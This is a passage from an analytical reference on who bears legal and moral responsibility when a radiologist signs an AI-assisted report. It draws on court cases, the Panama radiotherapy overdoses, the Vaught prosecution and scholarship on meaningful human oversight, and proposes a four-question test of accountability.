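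The decision sent the case to trial without finding Cerner liable, and because the opinion is unpublished, it does not bind later courts. Boranian (2022), writing on a blog about drug and device law, stressed that the confirmation screen had displayed the correct time. In dissent, Judge Wilkinson noted that staff had used the software for six years without mishap and described Booth's oversight and the hospital's lapses as a classic case of negligence. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it had "a deep pocket", after Virginia's limits on malpractice awards had kept an earlier settlement low.

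Wilkinson meant this as a criticism, but the incentive he described also works in the signer's favour. A state that limits malpractice awards gives badly injured patients a reason to sue the vendor too, even though that claim is harder to prove. He also warned that a defendant who fails to win before trial may have to settle for a very large sum, so a ruling like this one can be expensive for a company even without a verdict.

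The second alleged defect matters most for radiology. A program that lets a physician approve 30 orders unseen resembles one that lets a radiologist sign a batch of AI-drafted reports without opening the scans. Vendors might prefer to treat the signature as proof that the radiologist checked everything, but after *Lowe*, a patient's lawyer can reply that making it easy to sign without looking is itself a design defect, at least where they can identify a recognised standard that the design violates.

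### When the hospital shares the liability

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for employees' negligence in the course of their work. A hospital that employs the radiologist is therefore usually liable for a negligent reading, whether or not software played a part. If the radiologist belongs to an independent group, the patient may still hold the hospital liable by showing that it presented the radiologist as its own. This argument suits radiology because patients rarely choose or even meet the person who reads their scan. Some courts also require proof that the patient would have refused the care if they had known the radiologist was not a hospital employee.

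Under both routes, the hospital may pay, but only after a court finds, or the parties assume in settling, that the radiologist was negligent. In the terms used for Elish's cases, these rules move the liability to the hospital but leave the blame on the signer.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. Mello and Guha cite a suit against St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta over its alleged failure to update the software on a surgical microscope. Hospitals already have a duty to check the competence of the physicians they admit to their staff, and a patient's lawyer could argue for a similar duty to check an AI program before using it. Courts have been cautious about extending such duties. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court considered whether a hospital had to investigate the safety of jaw implants its surgeons used. The judges refused to hold the hospital strictly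 liable for a badly designed implant, but left open whether it could be negligent for not investigating. They worried that a duty to investigate might raise the cost of care without making patients safer.

Professional guidance could strengthen the argument against the hospital. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on responsible use of AI. OR Manager (2025) reports that it recommends multidisciplinary teams to govern AI. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2025), an opinion article in *JAMA*, a physician who is sued could cite the guidance to emphasise the organisation's responsibility, which might reduce or avoid the physician's liability. The article adds that hospitals unable to comply would be in a difficult position, which is a worry for small ones.

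To make that argument, the radiologist needs evidence about the software, such as which version was running, what threshold it used and what appeared on the screen. Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the logs and performance data that would explain a failure. Unless the hospital secures access to them in its contract, the signed report may be the best-documented part of the event, and a lawyer will naturally build the case on it.

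### "Liability sinks" in England and Wales

Lawyers and clinicians in England have described the same pattern in their own legal system. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, the metal part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Usually, software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. National Health Service guidance in England requires a health professional to take the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues argue that the clinician then absorbs liability for a recommendation while having little control over how the system produced it.

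The Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main product liability statute in England and Wales, does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware. Even when software comes with hardware, a court assesses whether the product was defective when the maker supplied it, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. Makers can also argue that the defect was impossible to discover at the time. A patient could instead sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but would need far more evidence than for a claim against the doctor.

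The patient's easiest course is to show that the clinician was negligent and hold the employer liable, which also ensures that the defendant can pay. A clinician who loses can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages under a 1978 statute. But the clinician would first have to prove that the developer was liable to the patient, and so would face the same difficulties that led the patient not to sue the developer. The developer's contract may also rule out contribution.

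The article's argument is about how the law would apply, and it includes no case in which the law was applied this way. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink". The legal reasoning is still convincing because it follows from the ordinary incentives of someone choosing whom to sue. "Sink" is a less apt word for the money, since the employer normally pays. The clinician is left with the finding of fault, and the article describes how doctors involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and worse.

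Radiology doesn't fit the model perfectly. Lawton and colleagues are less concerned about software that gives clinicians information to weigh for themselves, and they place most current radiology AI in that group because it highlights areas and suggests diagnoses without completing the report. An AI-drafted report is closer to what worries them because it gives the radiologist a finished conclusion to accept or rewrite. The radiologist can still check the draft against the scan, whereas a doctor often has nothing so direct to check a treatment recommendation against.

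### What medical boards expect

A radiologist who pays no damages can still lose the right to practise. State medical boards license and discipline American physicians, and in April 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, adopted the policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Law360 reports that, under this policy, physicians breach their professional duties if they do not apply human judgement to "any output of AI". The physician remains responsible even if the hospital supplied the software.

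The policy does not bind the state boards, but lawyers writing for JD Supra consider it significant because the federation's members are the agencies that regulate physicians and representatives of nine boards helped write it. A judge might also admit it as evidence of what careful physicians do.

This standard is in one way fairer to a signer than a malpractice suit, because it concerns whether the radiologist exercised judgement. Someone who studied the scan carefully and still missed the tumour would have complied. A radiologist who approved drafts unread, as The Radiology Group's "Radiologist A" did, would have violated it even if every draft was correct. But the boards have no authority over a vendor that sets a poor threshold or a hospital that allows thirty seconds per scan.

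The rule is also hard to apply to software that works without a physician. If it covers "any output", a doctor who signs a batch of X-rays that a program has cleared as normal would have to apply judgement to each one, which would remove most of the reason for using the program. In May 2026 the federation set up a group to draft recommendations for regulating AI in medical practice, with particular attention to tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

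## Have people who checked a machine's work been punished for its failures?

Courts in Panama and Tennessee have convicted health workers after fatal errors that involved a computer. Neither case concerned a radiology report, but the defendants, like a radiologist signing a report, were the last people to handle a machine's output before it reached the patient.

### The overdoses in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City is the country's only public radiotherapy centre. Its staff aim beams of radiation at a tumour from several sides and use metal blocks to shield healthy tissue. A physician prescribes the dose, and a medical physicist calculates how many minutes each beam must stay on to deliver it. In 2000 the physicists did this with a program from Multidata Systems International, a small company in St. Louis.

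The program accepted at most four blocks per beam when calculating how the dose would spread through the body. One oncologist wanted a fifth block for some patients, to protect scar tissue left by a hysterectomy. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that the program would accept several blocks entered as one shape.

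Panama later asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for help. The agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) found that the physicists had traced one loop along the inner edges of the blocks and a second along the outer edges. The program calculated roughly the right time if the loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the right time if both ran the same way. It gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in their correct positions either way.

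Nobody wrote the new method down, and the physicists did not always trace the loops in the same way. The medical physicist Cari Borrás, who investigated the accident for the Pan American Health Organization, reports in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) that the physicists entered the blocks as one shape for 56 patients and happened to trace the loops in the harmful direction for 28 of them. Those 28 received on average 65% more radiation than their doctors had prescribed, and some received more than double the prescribed dose. By August 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation, mostly damage to the rectum.

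### The missing check

Multidata instructed users in its manual to verify the program's results by independent means. The institute's physicists checked each other's work, but only for errors in copying numbers from the prescription and the printout to the patient's chart. Nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand or measured the dose in a tank of water.

The hand calculation is short. One patient's front beam ran for 1.4 minutes on a machine that delivered 1.75 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) a minute. Multiplying these by correction factors for the tumour's depth (0.52), the beam's size (1.05) and the tray that held the blocks (0.982) gives about 1.3 gray. The other three beams added 3.2 gray, for a total of 4.5 gray in one session. The institute normally prescribed 1.8 to 2 gray a session.

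In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the charts. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they assumed the computer's figures were correct. One of them, Olivia Saldaña, told prosecutors that she found the error by accident on 2 March 2001, when she noticed that two patients with similar treatment areas and depths had very different treatment times (McCormick 2004, *Can Software Kill?*).

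The physicists were also overworked. Saldaña said that two of the original five had left and the other three sometimes worked 16-hour days. The institute treated all its external-beam patients on one machine, more than 70 a day by Borrás's count and more than 100 by Saldaña's. In 1997 the staff had warned in a report for the health ministry that patients might receive overdoses through human error unless conditions improved.

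Outside supervision did not catch the problem either. The institute had applied for a licence for its radiotherapy department in 1997 and still did not have one. Auditors tested the software in February 2001, while patients were receiving overdoses, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering data. They tested it with a single block and found its results accurate to within 2.1%.

### What the software maker knew

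After the accident, FDA inspectors visited Multidata and found at least six complaints about calculation errors caused by the program mishandling certain block shapes. According to the inspectors, the company had known of this failure since at least September 1992, and it installed the program in Panama in 1993. McCormick also obtained the FDA's records of inspections in 1993, 1995 and 1998. Each had found poor testing and complaint handling, and Multidata never answered the warning letter that followed the 1998 inspection.

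Multidata's general business manager, Mick Conley, blamed the users. He said the program had calculated the correct dose for the data it was given, and that the staff would have noticed the unexpected result if they had checked. But the company changed the program in late 2001 to reject invalid shapes, which shows that a safeguard inside the software was possible.

Whether the physicists broke the rules is less clear than Conley suggested. Borrás considers the new method a violation of the manual's instructions, but adds that good software would have alerted the user. The IAEA team found that the manual stated the four-block limit without explaining how to trace the blocks. The manual also said that the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or counterclockwise. This applied to a single outline, but a physicist could easily conclude that direction did not matter.

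The physicists still had good reason to test their method, since they knew they were working around a limit. Only three of the overexposed patients had five blocks, so the fifth block does not explain most of the harm. The physicists used the method for the other patients because it was quicker. In a statement on the accident, the FDA listed the missing verification, how the staff entered the data and how the program interpreted it as contributing factors, and did not rank them.

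### Who answered for the overdoses

Panama's health ministry attributed the overdoses to human error, according to Clinica's *Panama radiation overdose case was "human error"*. In August 2001 it penalised 12 employees. According to AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees* (2001), it dismissed two physicists and permanently barred them from the profession, and barred a third from related work for three years. It also dismissed one oncologist, suspended four others and censured four technicians. Doctors at the institute called the penalties excessive, given how few people worked there.

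Prosecutors charged only the three physicists. They sought second-degree murder convictions, arguing that the defendants had changed the software, although the physicists had changed only how they entered the data. On 18 November 2004 the court convicted Saldaña and Alexis Alveo of involuntary manslaughter, sentenced them to four years in prison and acquitted Álvaro Mejía. Conley told Baseline, a technology magazine, that the ruling did not surprise him and he thought the physicists had been negligent.

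La Estrella's undated article *The low cost of lives* reports that a judge replaced the prison terms with fines of $7,300 each for Saldaña and Alveo and $14,600 for Mejía, payable to the national treasury. The article describes Mejía as convicted, so a later ruling presumably overturned his acquittal.

Multidata faced no criminal trial. In May 2003 it accepted a court order barring it from making or selling radiotherapy devices in the United States until it fixed its procedures, though it could still export them. The FDA's commissioner said the company had a nine-year history of violations and had put public health at risk.

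Patients and their families did sue Multidata and the companies connected to the radiation machine, filing in Missouri in October 2001. The Missouri courts held that the case belonged in Panama, where courts dismissed related claims on procedural grounds. The families then sued in Texas. In April 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in *Johnston v. Multidata Systems International Corp* (King, 2008) that Texas had no jurisdiction over the defendants. After more than six years of litigation in the United States, no judge there had decided whether the software was defective. Even a victory might have brought the families little, since Multidata had fewer than 15 employees and sales of about $2 million a year.

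Elish's concept partly fits the physicists. They had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because a routine calculation would have exposed the error. But Multidata had known of the fault for about eight years, and the institute had ignored its staff's warnings. The people who typed in the data still received the most serious punishments.

A lecture at Gresham College (2018) argues that pursuing individual clinicians takes attention away from the problems that led to their errors. Panama is only partly an example of this, because the convictions did not prevent reform. The institute later moved its radiotherapy to a new building with three modern machines, increased its physicists to five and set up a committee that reviews safety every week, although patients had died before the money arrived.

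### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was recovering from a brain bleed and was anxious about a scan. The hospital kept drugs in automated cabinets, which normally release only what a pharmacist has approved for the patient.

The doctor had ordered Versed, but the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam, so Vaught did not find it when she typed "VE". She switched on the override function, which gives access to drugs that no pharmacist has approved for that patient, and typed "VE" again. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left. Murphey died the next day.

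Vaught reported her mistake at once. Tennessee's nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation and allowed her to have the conviction cleared if she completed it.

Several facts support calling Vaught a moral crumple zone. She testified that nurses at Vanderbilt used the override function every day, partly because a new records system had caused delays at the cabinets. The cabinet let her search on two letters, which made it easy to pick the wrong drug. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, has since urged hospitals to require at least five letters. The scanning area had no barcode reader to compare the drug with the order. Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators as it should have, and it settled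 privately with the family. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

The case against calling her a moral crumple zone is stronger. The cabinet released the drug she selected, so it did not malfunction. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix first, and the vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. She did not compare the name on the vial with the order, and she did not stay to watch Murphey. A hospital witness testified that the cabinet problems had been resolved weeks earlier. Even if overrides were routine and the search function was poor, reading the name on the vial would have prevented the death.

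So only one of the two complaints in Elish's concept applies here. The hospital escaped blame it deserved, but Vaught was not blamed for something outside her control. Not every clinician who misses a machine's error is in Vaught's position. Reading a label takes a second and gives a definite answer, but a radiologist can search a whole scan carefully and still miss a faint tumour. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report without opening the scan is a closer parallel to Vaught.

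### Imaging software in court

Radiology has no well-known counterpart to either case. The prosecution of Rajashakher Reddy, for instance, concerned reports drafted by technicians, not by software.

Published decisions that depended on what CAD, the early software for marking mammograms, had marked are very hard to find, which fits the scarcity of precedents that experts described to Bettelheim. Yet CAD was the imaging software most likely to produce a body of case law. By the late 2000s radiologists were using it for most screening mammograms in the United States, and missed breast cancer is one of the most common reasons for suing a radiologist. A patient's lawyer could point to a mark that the radiologist had dismissed, and a defence lawyer could point to the absence of a mark.

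No published judgment appears to hold a maker of image-reading AI liable to a patient for a missed finding. The nearest decisions concern other kinds of software, such as the heart-screening program in *Sampson v. HeartWise*. A patient may have named an imaging-AI vendor in a complaint by late 2026, but complaints that courts never rule on are hard to find in the published record.

The lack of judgments is poor evidence that such disputes don't occur. Many claims settle privately, and a jury verdict that nobody appeals usually leaves no written opinion. A vendor might also reimburse a hospital under an indemnification clause without appearing in the case. In some claims, the patient's side may not know that software was used, because the signed report need not mention it and the hospital may not have kept the software's marks.

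Cases also take years to reach judgment, so a count of judgments can reveal little. If software and a radiologist both miss a small lung tumour in 2024, the patient may learn of it in 2026 and sue in 2027, and an appeal could run into the 2030s. In the Panama litigation, no American court had ruled against Multidata for a defective product by 2008, although the FDA had documented the defect seven years earlier.

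A shortage of cases against vendors could therefore mean either that imaging AI rarely causes harm that a careful radiologist would have prevented, or that it regularly causes such harm but patients sue only the radiologist and the hospital. Malpractice insurers could help show which is true, because their files include settled claims, but only if those files record whether software was in use and what it showed.

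### Who could have prevented the harm, and who paid?

Borrás describes two other radiotherapy accidents that help show what determines who is punished. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist misread decimal fractions of a minute as seconds when calibrating a machine, and 114 patients received too much radiation. A court sentenced him to six years in prison. At a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, staff did not fully understand their planning software, and between 1982 and 1990 they gave 1,045 patients too little radiation. Cancer returned in the treated area in 492 of them.

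| Accident | Who could have prevented it | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Panama, 2000–2001 | The physicists, by recalculating the times; Multidata, by fixing a known fault; the institute, by requiring tests of new methods | The physicists, with convictions, fines and work bans; Multidata lost its US market but had paid no damages through US courts by 2008 |
| Nashville, 2017 | Vaught, by reading the label; the hospital, by restricting overrides and installing a barcode reader | Vaught, with a conviction and the loss of her licence; the hospital, with a private settlement |
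| Costa Rica, 1996 | The physicist; the hospital, by having someone repeat the measurement | The physicist, with a prison sentence; the public agency that ran the hospital, with compensation |
| Stoke-on-Trent, 1982–1990 | The staff and the hospital, by testing the software | The health authority, with £2 million for 80 patients who sued |

The Costa Rican case weakens the idea that automation explains the Panama convictions. No software misled anyone in Costa Rica, yet the physicist there received a longer sentence than his colleagues in Panama. Courts may punish whoever made the fatal calculation, whether or not a computer was involved. Borrás complains that courts try physicists for overdoses while the physicians in charge are not charged, although international safety standards make the physician responsible for the patient's exposure.

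Of the four cases, the underdosing at Stoke-on-Trent is the most like a missed tumour. Doctors can recognise the radiation injuries an overdose causes, and a paralysing drug kills within minutes or hours. But when too little radiation lets a cancer grow back, or a missed tumour keeps growing, the harm looks like the ordinary course of the disease. Borrás notes that radiation regulators investigate overdoses and not recurrences. This slender evidence suggests that a radiologist who misses a tumour the software also missed is more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution, and that some patients will never learn they had grounds for a claim.

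## When does a signature carry real accountability?

The physicists in Panama and the nurse in Nashville all had some control over what went wrong, but people can disagree about how much blame that control justified. Elish's concept doesn't give a way to measure this. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have tried to define when someone supervising a machine really controls it. They mostly had weapons or government decisions in mind, but much of their work also applies to radiology.

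### What counts as control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* with the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that a person can be present and still lack control, for instance if they only press a button when a light comes on. They proposed two conditions that a system has to meet to be under meaningful human control.

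Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed to do this. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A chest X-ray program could similarly go wrong if it learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It would look accurate on treated patients but miss the untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis. A radiologist could not detect this from one correct result and would need accuracy figures for different kinds of patients, including the hospital's own.

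The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how different people can each have one kind of understanding while no one has both. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle the decisions, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In radiology, a vendor's engineers might know that their program misses many faint tumours and expect radiologists to find them, while the radiologists know they will be held responsible for their reports but think the program misses almost nothing. A radiologist's signature meets the tracing condition only if someone tells the radiologist what the engineers know.

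Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked more closely at the individual supervisor. They argue that a person supervises a system effectively only with all four of these:

| Condition | Meaning | What a radiologist would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference | Freedom to change any finding, in time for the change to reach the treating doctor |
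| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise the risk and act on it | The images, earlier scans, the patient's history, and a fair idea of where the software fails |
| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and follow through | Enough rest and time to search the whole scan |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A wish to find disease that outweighs the wish to clear the queue |

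In their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. Fitting intentions make a responsible person effective as well. A radiologist who could have found a tumour but didn't bother to look is therefore fully responsible, while one who was too exhausted to concentrate may not be.

Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Editing an AI-drafted report is a pseudo-option if the emergency department has already acted on the draft. An override that takes several extra clicks is still a real option, though the hospital has made it unattractive.

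Their account improves on Elish's by dividing control into parts that an investigator can check one by one. But they describe effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also caution against using their definition of responsibility as a legal one.

### Rules that assume people can supervise machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for people to supervise government algorithms. It finds that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could do this, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. For example, London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

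Green's second argument, which is close to Elish's, is that once a rule requires a human check, agencies feel safe adopting faulty tools, and the person doing the check takes the blame when a tool fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

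Agencies and vendors can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and also defend it by pointing to the people who check it. A radiology vendor would be doing this if it advertised that its program finds cancers radiologists miss, while its contract made radiologists responsible for finding every cancer the program misses.

Green's conclusion is too strong for radiology as a whole. Many of the algorithms in the survey predict future behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge has nothing to compare the prediction with. A radiologist can compare a flag with the image, and in the Swedish trial radiologists using software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Green's argument is much stronger for tumours that the software leaves unmarked, where Taib's readers did far worse with software than without it.

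Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to obtain public approval before using it. A hospital could adopt the first requirement by measuring how often its own radiologists catch the program's errors before it counts their signatures as a safeguard.

Counting overrides would be a poor substitute for this because, as Green points out, people often override algorithms wrongly. Some official guidance suggests that a person who nearly always agrees with a machine isn't really deciding. In the pulmonary embolism records, though, high agreement mostly reflected how few patients had clots, so a hospital that demanded more disagreement would probably get more mistakes.

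### What is the signer there to do?

A hospital may want a radiologist's signature for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers give to a person inside an automated process. The examples and requirements below apply these roles to radiology.

| Role | What it would mean in radiology | What the radiologist would need |
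|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Changing a wrong finding | The images, time and authority |
| Taking over in a failure | Reading scans when the software is down | Regular practice without it |
| Justifying decisions | Explaining a diagnosis to the treating doctor | His or her own grounds for it |
| Protecting dignity | Giving the patient's case a person's attention | Time to give it |
| Taking responsibility | Answering for a mistake | Power, information, judgement and time |
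| Standing in | Showing that the hospital has done something about the risk | Only a name |
| Slowing things down | Limiting how fast reports go out | Permission to be slow |
| Keeping a job | Remaining on the staff | Only a post |
| Linking people to the system | Passing on the software's result | The ability to explain it |

One person often fills several of these roles. Problems arise when a hospital announces one role but equips the radiologist for another, for instance when it promises patients that a radiologist corrects the software's errors but gives the radiologist only enough time to sign. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers either state the role themselves or require the system's designers and users to do so. They suspect designers would be reluctant to admit that a person is there to absorb liability.

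Crootof and colleagues give the most practical account of responsibility for radiology. A person with "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision may legitimately answer for it. When software only presents information for a physician to consider, they conclude that the physician remains responsible as long as the system works as described. A person without real authority can still be held liable, and they reserve "moral crumple zone" for cases where this protects somebody else, such as the designer or the buyer.

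Doctors also have an interest in how their role is described. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that a doctor stays involved. Radiologists who want to keep their role have a reason to overstate how many of the software's errors they catch. If people believe them, those radiologists will find it harder to argue after a missed tumour that nobody could have caught it.

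### The "token gesture" test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces, according to the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection at the time. The guidelines require human review to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

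AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, adds that the reviewer needs independence, practical means and time. An automated diagnosis needs a reviewer from the relevant specialty who knows enough to dispute it. Even a qualified reviewer could not properly check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider more than the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For a radiologist, that could mean considering earlier scans or symptoms that the software never received.

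The European test goes further than Medicare's rule for teaching hospitals because it also requires that the reviewer could have changed the result. A radiologist who studied every image but had no practical way to reject the software's conclusion would satisfy Medicare's rule and fail the European test.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, shows how authority can exist only on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The supervisor recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on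 its advice.

This body of law determines whether data protection rights apply, not whether a radiologist was negligent. A scan report may not count as a decision, because it is usually advice to another doctor. However, the EU's Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023, in a case about a score produced by the company SCHUFA, that producing a score automatically can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it decisively. By analogy, a report that software issues without a radiologist might qualify if the treating doctor sends the patient home because of it.

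### Four questions about a signature

The test below is this reference's own synthesis of these criteria, and no court or regulator has adopted it. It applies when a signed report that software helped produce contains an error.

1. Could an attentive, competent signer have caught the error?
2. Did the signer have the information and the authority to refuse the software's result?
3. Does the signer learn how such cases turn out?
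4. Do the vendor and the hospital still answer for their own share after the physician signs?

After a missed tumour, a hospital can estimate whether the signer could reasonably have caught it. It can mix the scan into a batch of ordinary ones and have several radiologists read the batch without knowing why. Some should work alone and others with the software, under the same conditions as the signer. If nearly all miss the tumour, the signer deserves little blame. If nearly all find it, the signer was probably responsible for the miss. If only those working alone find it, the sign-off arrangement contributed to the error.

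Taib's results suggest how large that contribution could be. With the program, the median reader's miss rate on the unmarked cancers rose by 32 percentage points to 61%, so about half of those misses might not have happened without it. This is a rough figure from a small pilot, and it can't show whether a particular miss would have happened anyway, which is why rereading the disputed scan matters.

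**Information and authority.** The signer needs the images, the patient's history and the program's known weaknesses, and must be free to reject its result without penalty. Time matters as much as formal power, but no single reading time suits every scan. The 19 seconds that radiologists came to spend on an X-ray with an AI draft would be far too short for a CT scan. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how human oversight of automated systems fails, concludes that the causes are often outside the person's control and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" people for them.

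A hospital can also weaken this authority by accident. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding when they can't think of a good explanation. If radiologists have to justify rejecting a flag but not accepting one, accepting is easier. Occasionally asking them for a written reason when they accept a flag would reduce the imbalance.

A signer who never hears what happened to patients cannot learn when to distrust the software. Learning this from experience is slow. At the rate in the earlier worked example, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about four cancers a year that the program had missed. Any that the radiologist also missed would be found months or years later, perhaps at another hospital.

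The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests quicker ways to learn: planting errors where they can't harm anyone, recording every override, and periodically testing staff without the software. A hospital could add old scans with known diagnoses to the queue and tell radiologists afterwards how they did, although reading them takes time away from real patients.

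Whether radiologists receive feedback matters less than the other questions when judging a single error. A radiologist who missed an obvious tumour can't use a lack of feedback on other patients as an excuse. But if feedback never arrives, the hospital has less reason to describe the signature as a check on the software.

The vendor chose how the program works, and the hospital chose the workload and what appears on the screen. They are accountable for those choices if someone can require them to explain their decisions after an error, if the records survive, and if they bear some of the cost. The checklist includes an investigation of root causes after every failure. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on AI and tort law, points to contractual limits on liability as one thing that distances AI makers from the harm their systems cause.

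Crootof and colleagues describe a naval accident in which the captain, whose role resembled the signing physician's, bore the blame alone. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel after its crew unknowingly transferred steering control on a new navigation system, and ten sailors died. The US Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers.

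In Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same risk, so holding the vendor accountable doesn't reduce what the signer has to explain. Damages differ because the shares must add up to the total. The last question therefore separates a signature that adds an accountable party from one that replaces others. A radiologist who could easily have caught an error should answer for it either way, but if nobody questions the hospital or the vendor, the signature has shielded them. Vaught's case followed this pattern. If the radiologist also had little chance of catching the error, or little freedom to act on it, he or she becomes a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

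### Applying the test to the four arrangements

Whether the radiologist can catch errors and refuse results depends largely on how the radiologist and the software divide the work. Feedback and the share of accountability that others carry depend more on the hospital's policies and contracts, so the table shows what each arrangement makes possible.

| Sign-off arrangement | Could a careful signer catch the error? | Information and authority to refuse? | Can the signer learn from outcomes? | Can others be made to answer? | Verdict |
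|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Radiologist reads first | Yes, if the disease is visible | Yes, given enough time | Yes, by comparing the saved first opinion with the outcome | Yes, because the record separates the two readings | Real accountability |
| (b) Software result on screen during the reading | Usually, but less often if the software marked nothing | Yes, though marks may steer the search | Yes, if the hospital saves the marks | Harder, because the readings are mixed | Real for flagged areas, partial for unmarked disease |
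| (c) Radiologist edits and signs an AI draft | Only by searching the scan, and omissions are hardest | Only with time to do more than proofread | Yes, if the hospital keeps the original draft | Only if the draft survives and the vendor accepts a share | Depends on workload and records |
| (d) Physician signs cleared scans in bulk | No, for an individual scan | Can reject the program, but knows nothing about each scan | Only through samples and follow-up | Yes, but the signature hides the need | Shield, unless the signature covers only the program's approval |
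| (d) Nobody signs | There is no signer | There is no signer | The hospital has to monitor results | They must, or nobody does | No signer to blame |

In (a), the radiologist looks for disease before the software can influence the search, so an overlooked tumour is usually the radiologist's own miss. This is especially clear with Vara's "safety net", which can add a finding but gives no reassurance that might lead the radiologist to drop one. When a system also shows negative results, a signer may abandon a correct first opinion, as some of Pesapane's readers did. The saved opinion would then prove that the radiologist had seen the problem, which makes the signer more responsible and also reveals the software's influence.

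The verdict on (b) depends on the kind of error. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag had ample control, as in Bernstein's stories. When a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark, the hospital should have to explain why it chose that display, and the vendor why it chose that threshold. Neither can do so without a record of what was on the screen.

Arrangement (c) resembles a senior radiologist signing a resident's report, but a program, unlike a resident, can't explain the draft, learn from the correction or answer for a serious mistake. Unless the vendor and the hospital take over the resident's part, the signer alone answers for work that two people used to answer for. The arrangement can still carry real accountability if the radiologist searches the scan before accepting the text and the hospital allows time for it. If the hospital schedules only enough time to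 proofread the text, it should expect to answer for any errors missed as a result.

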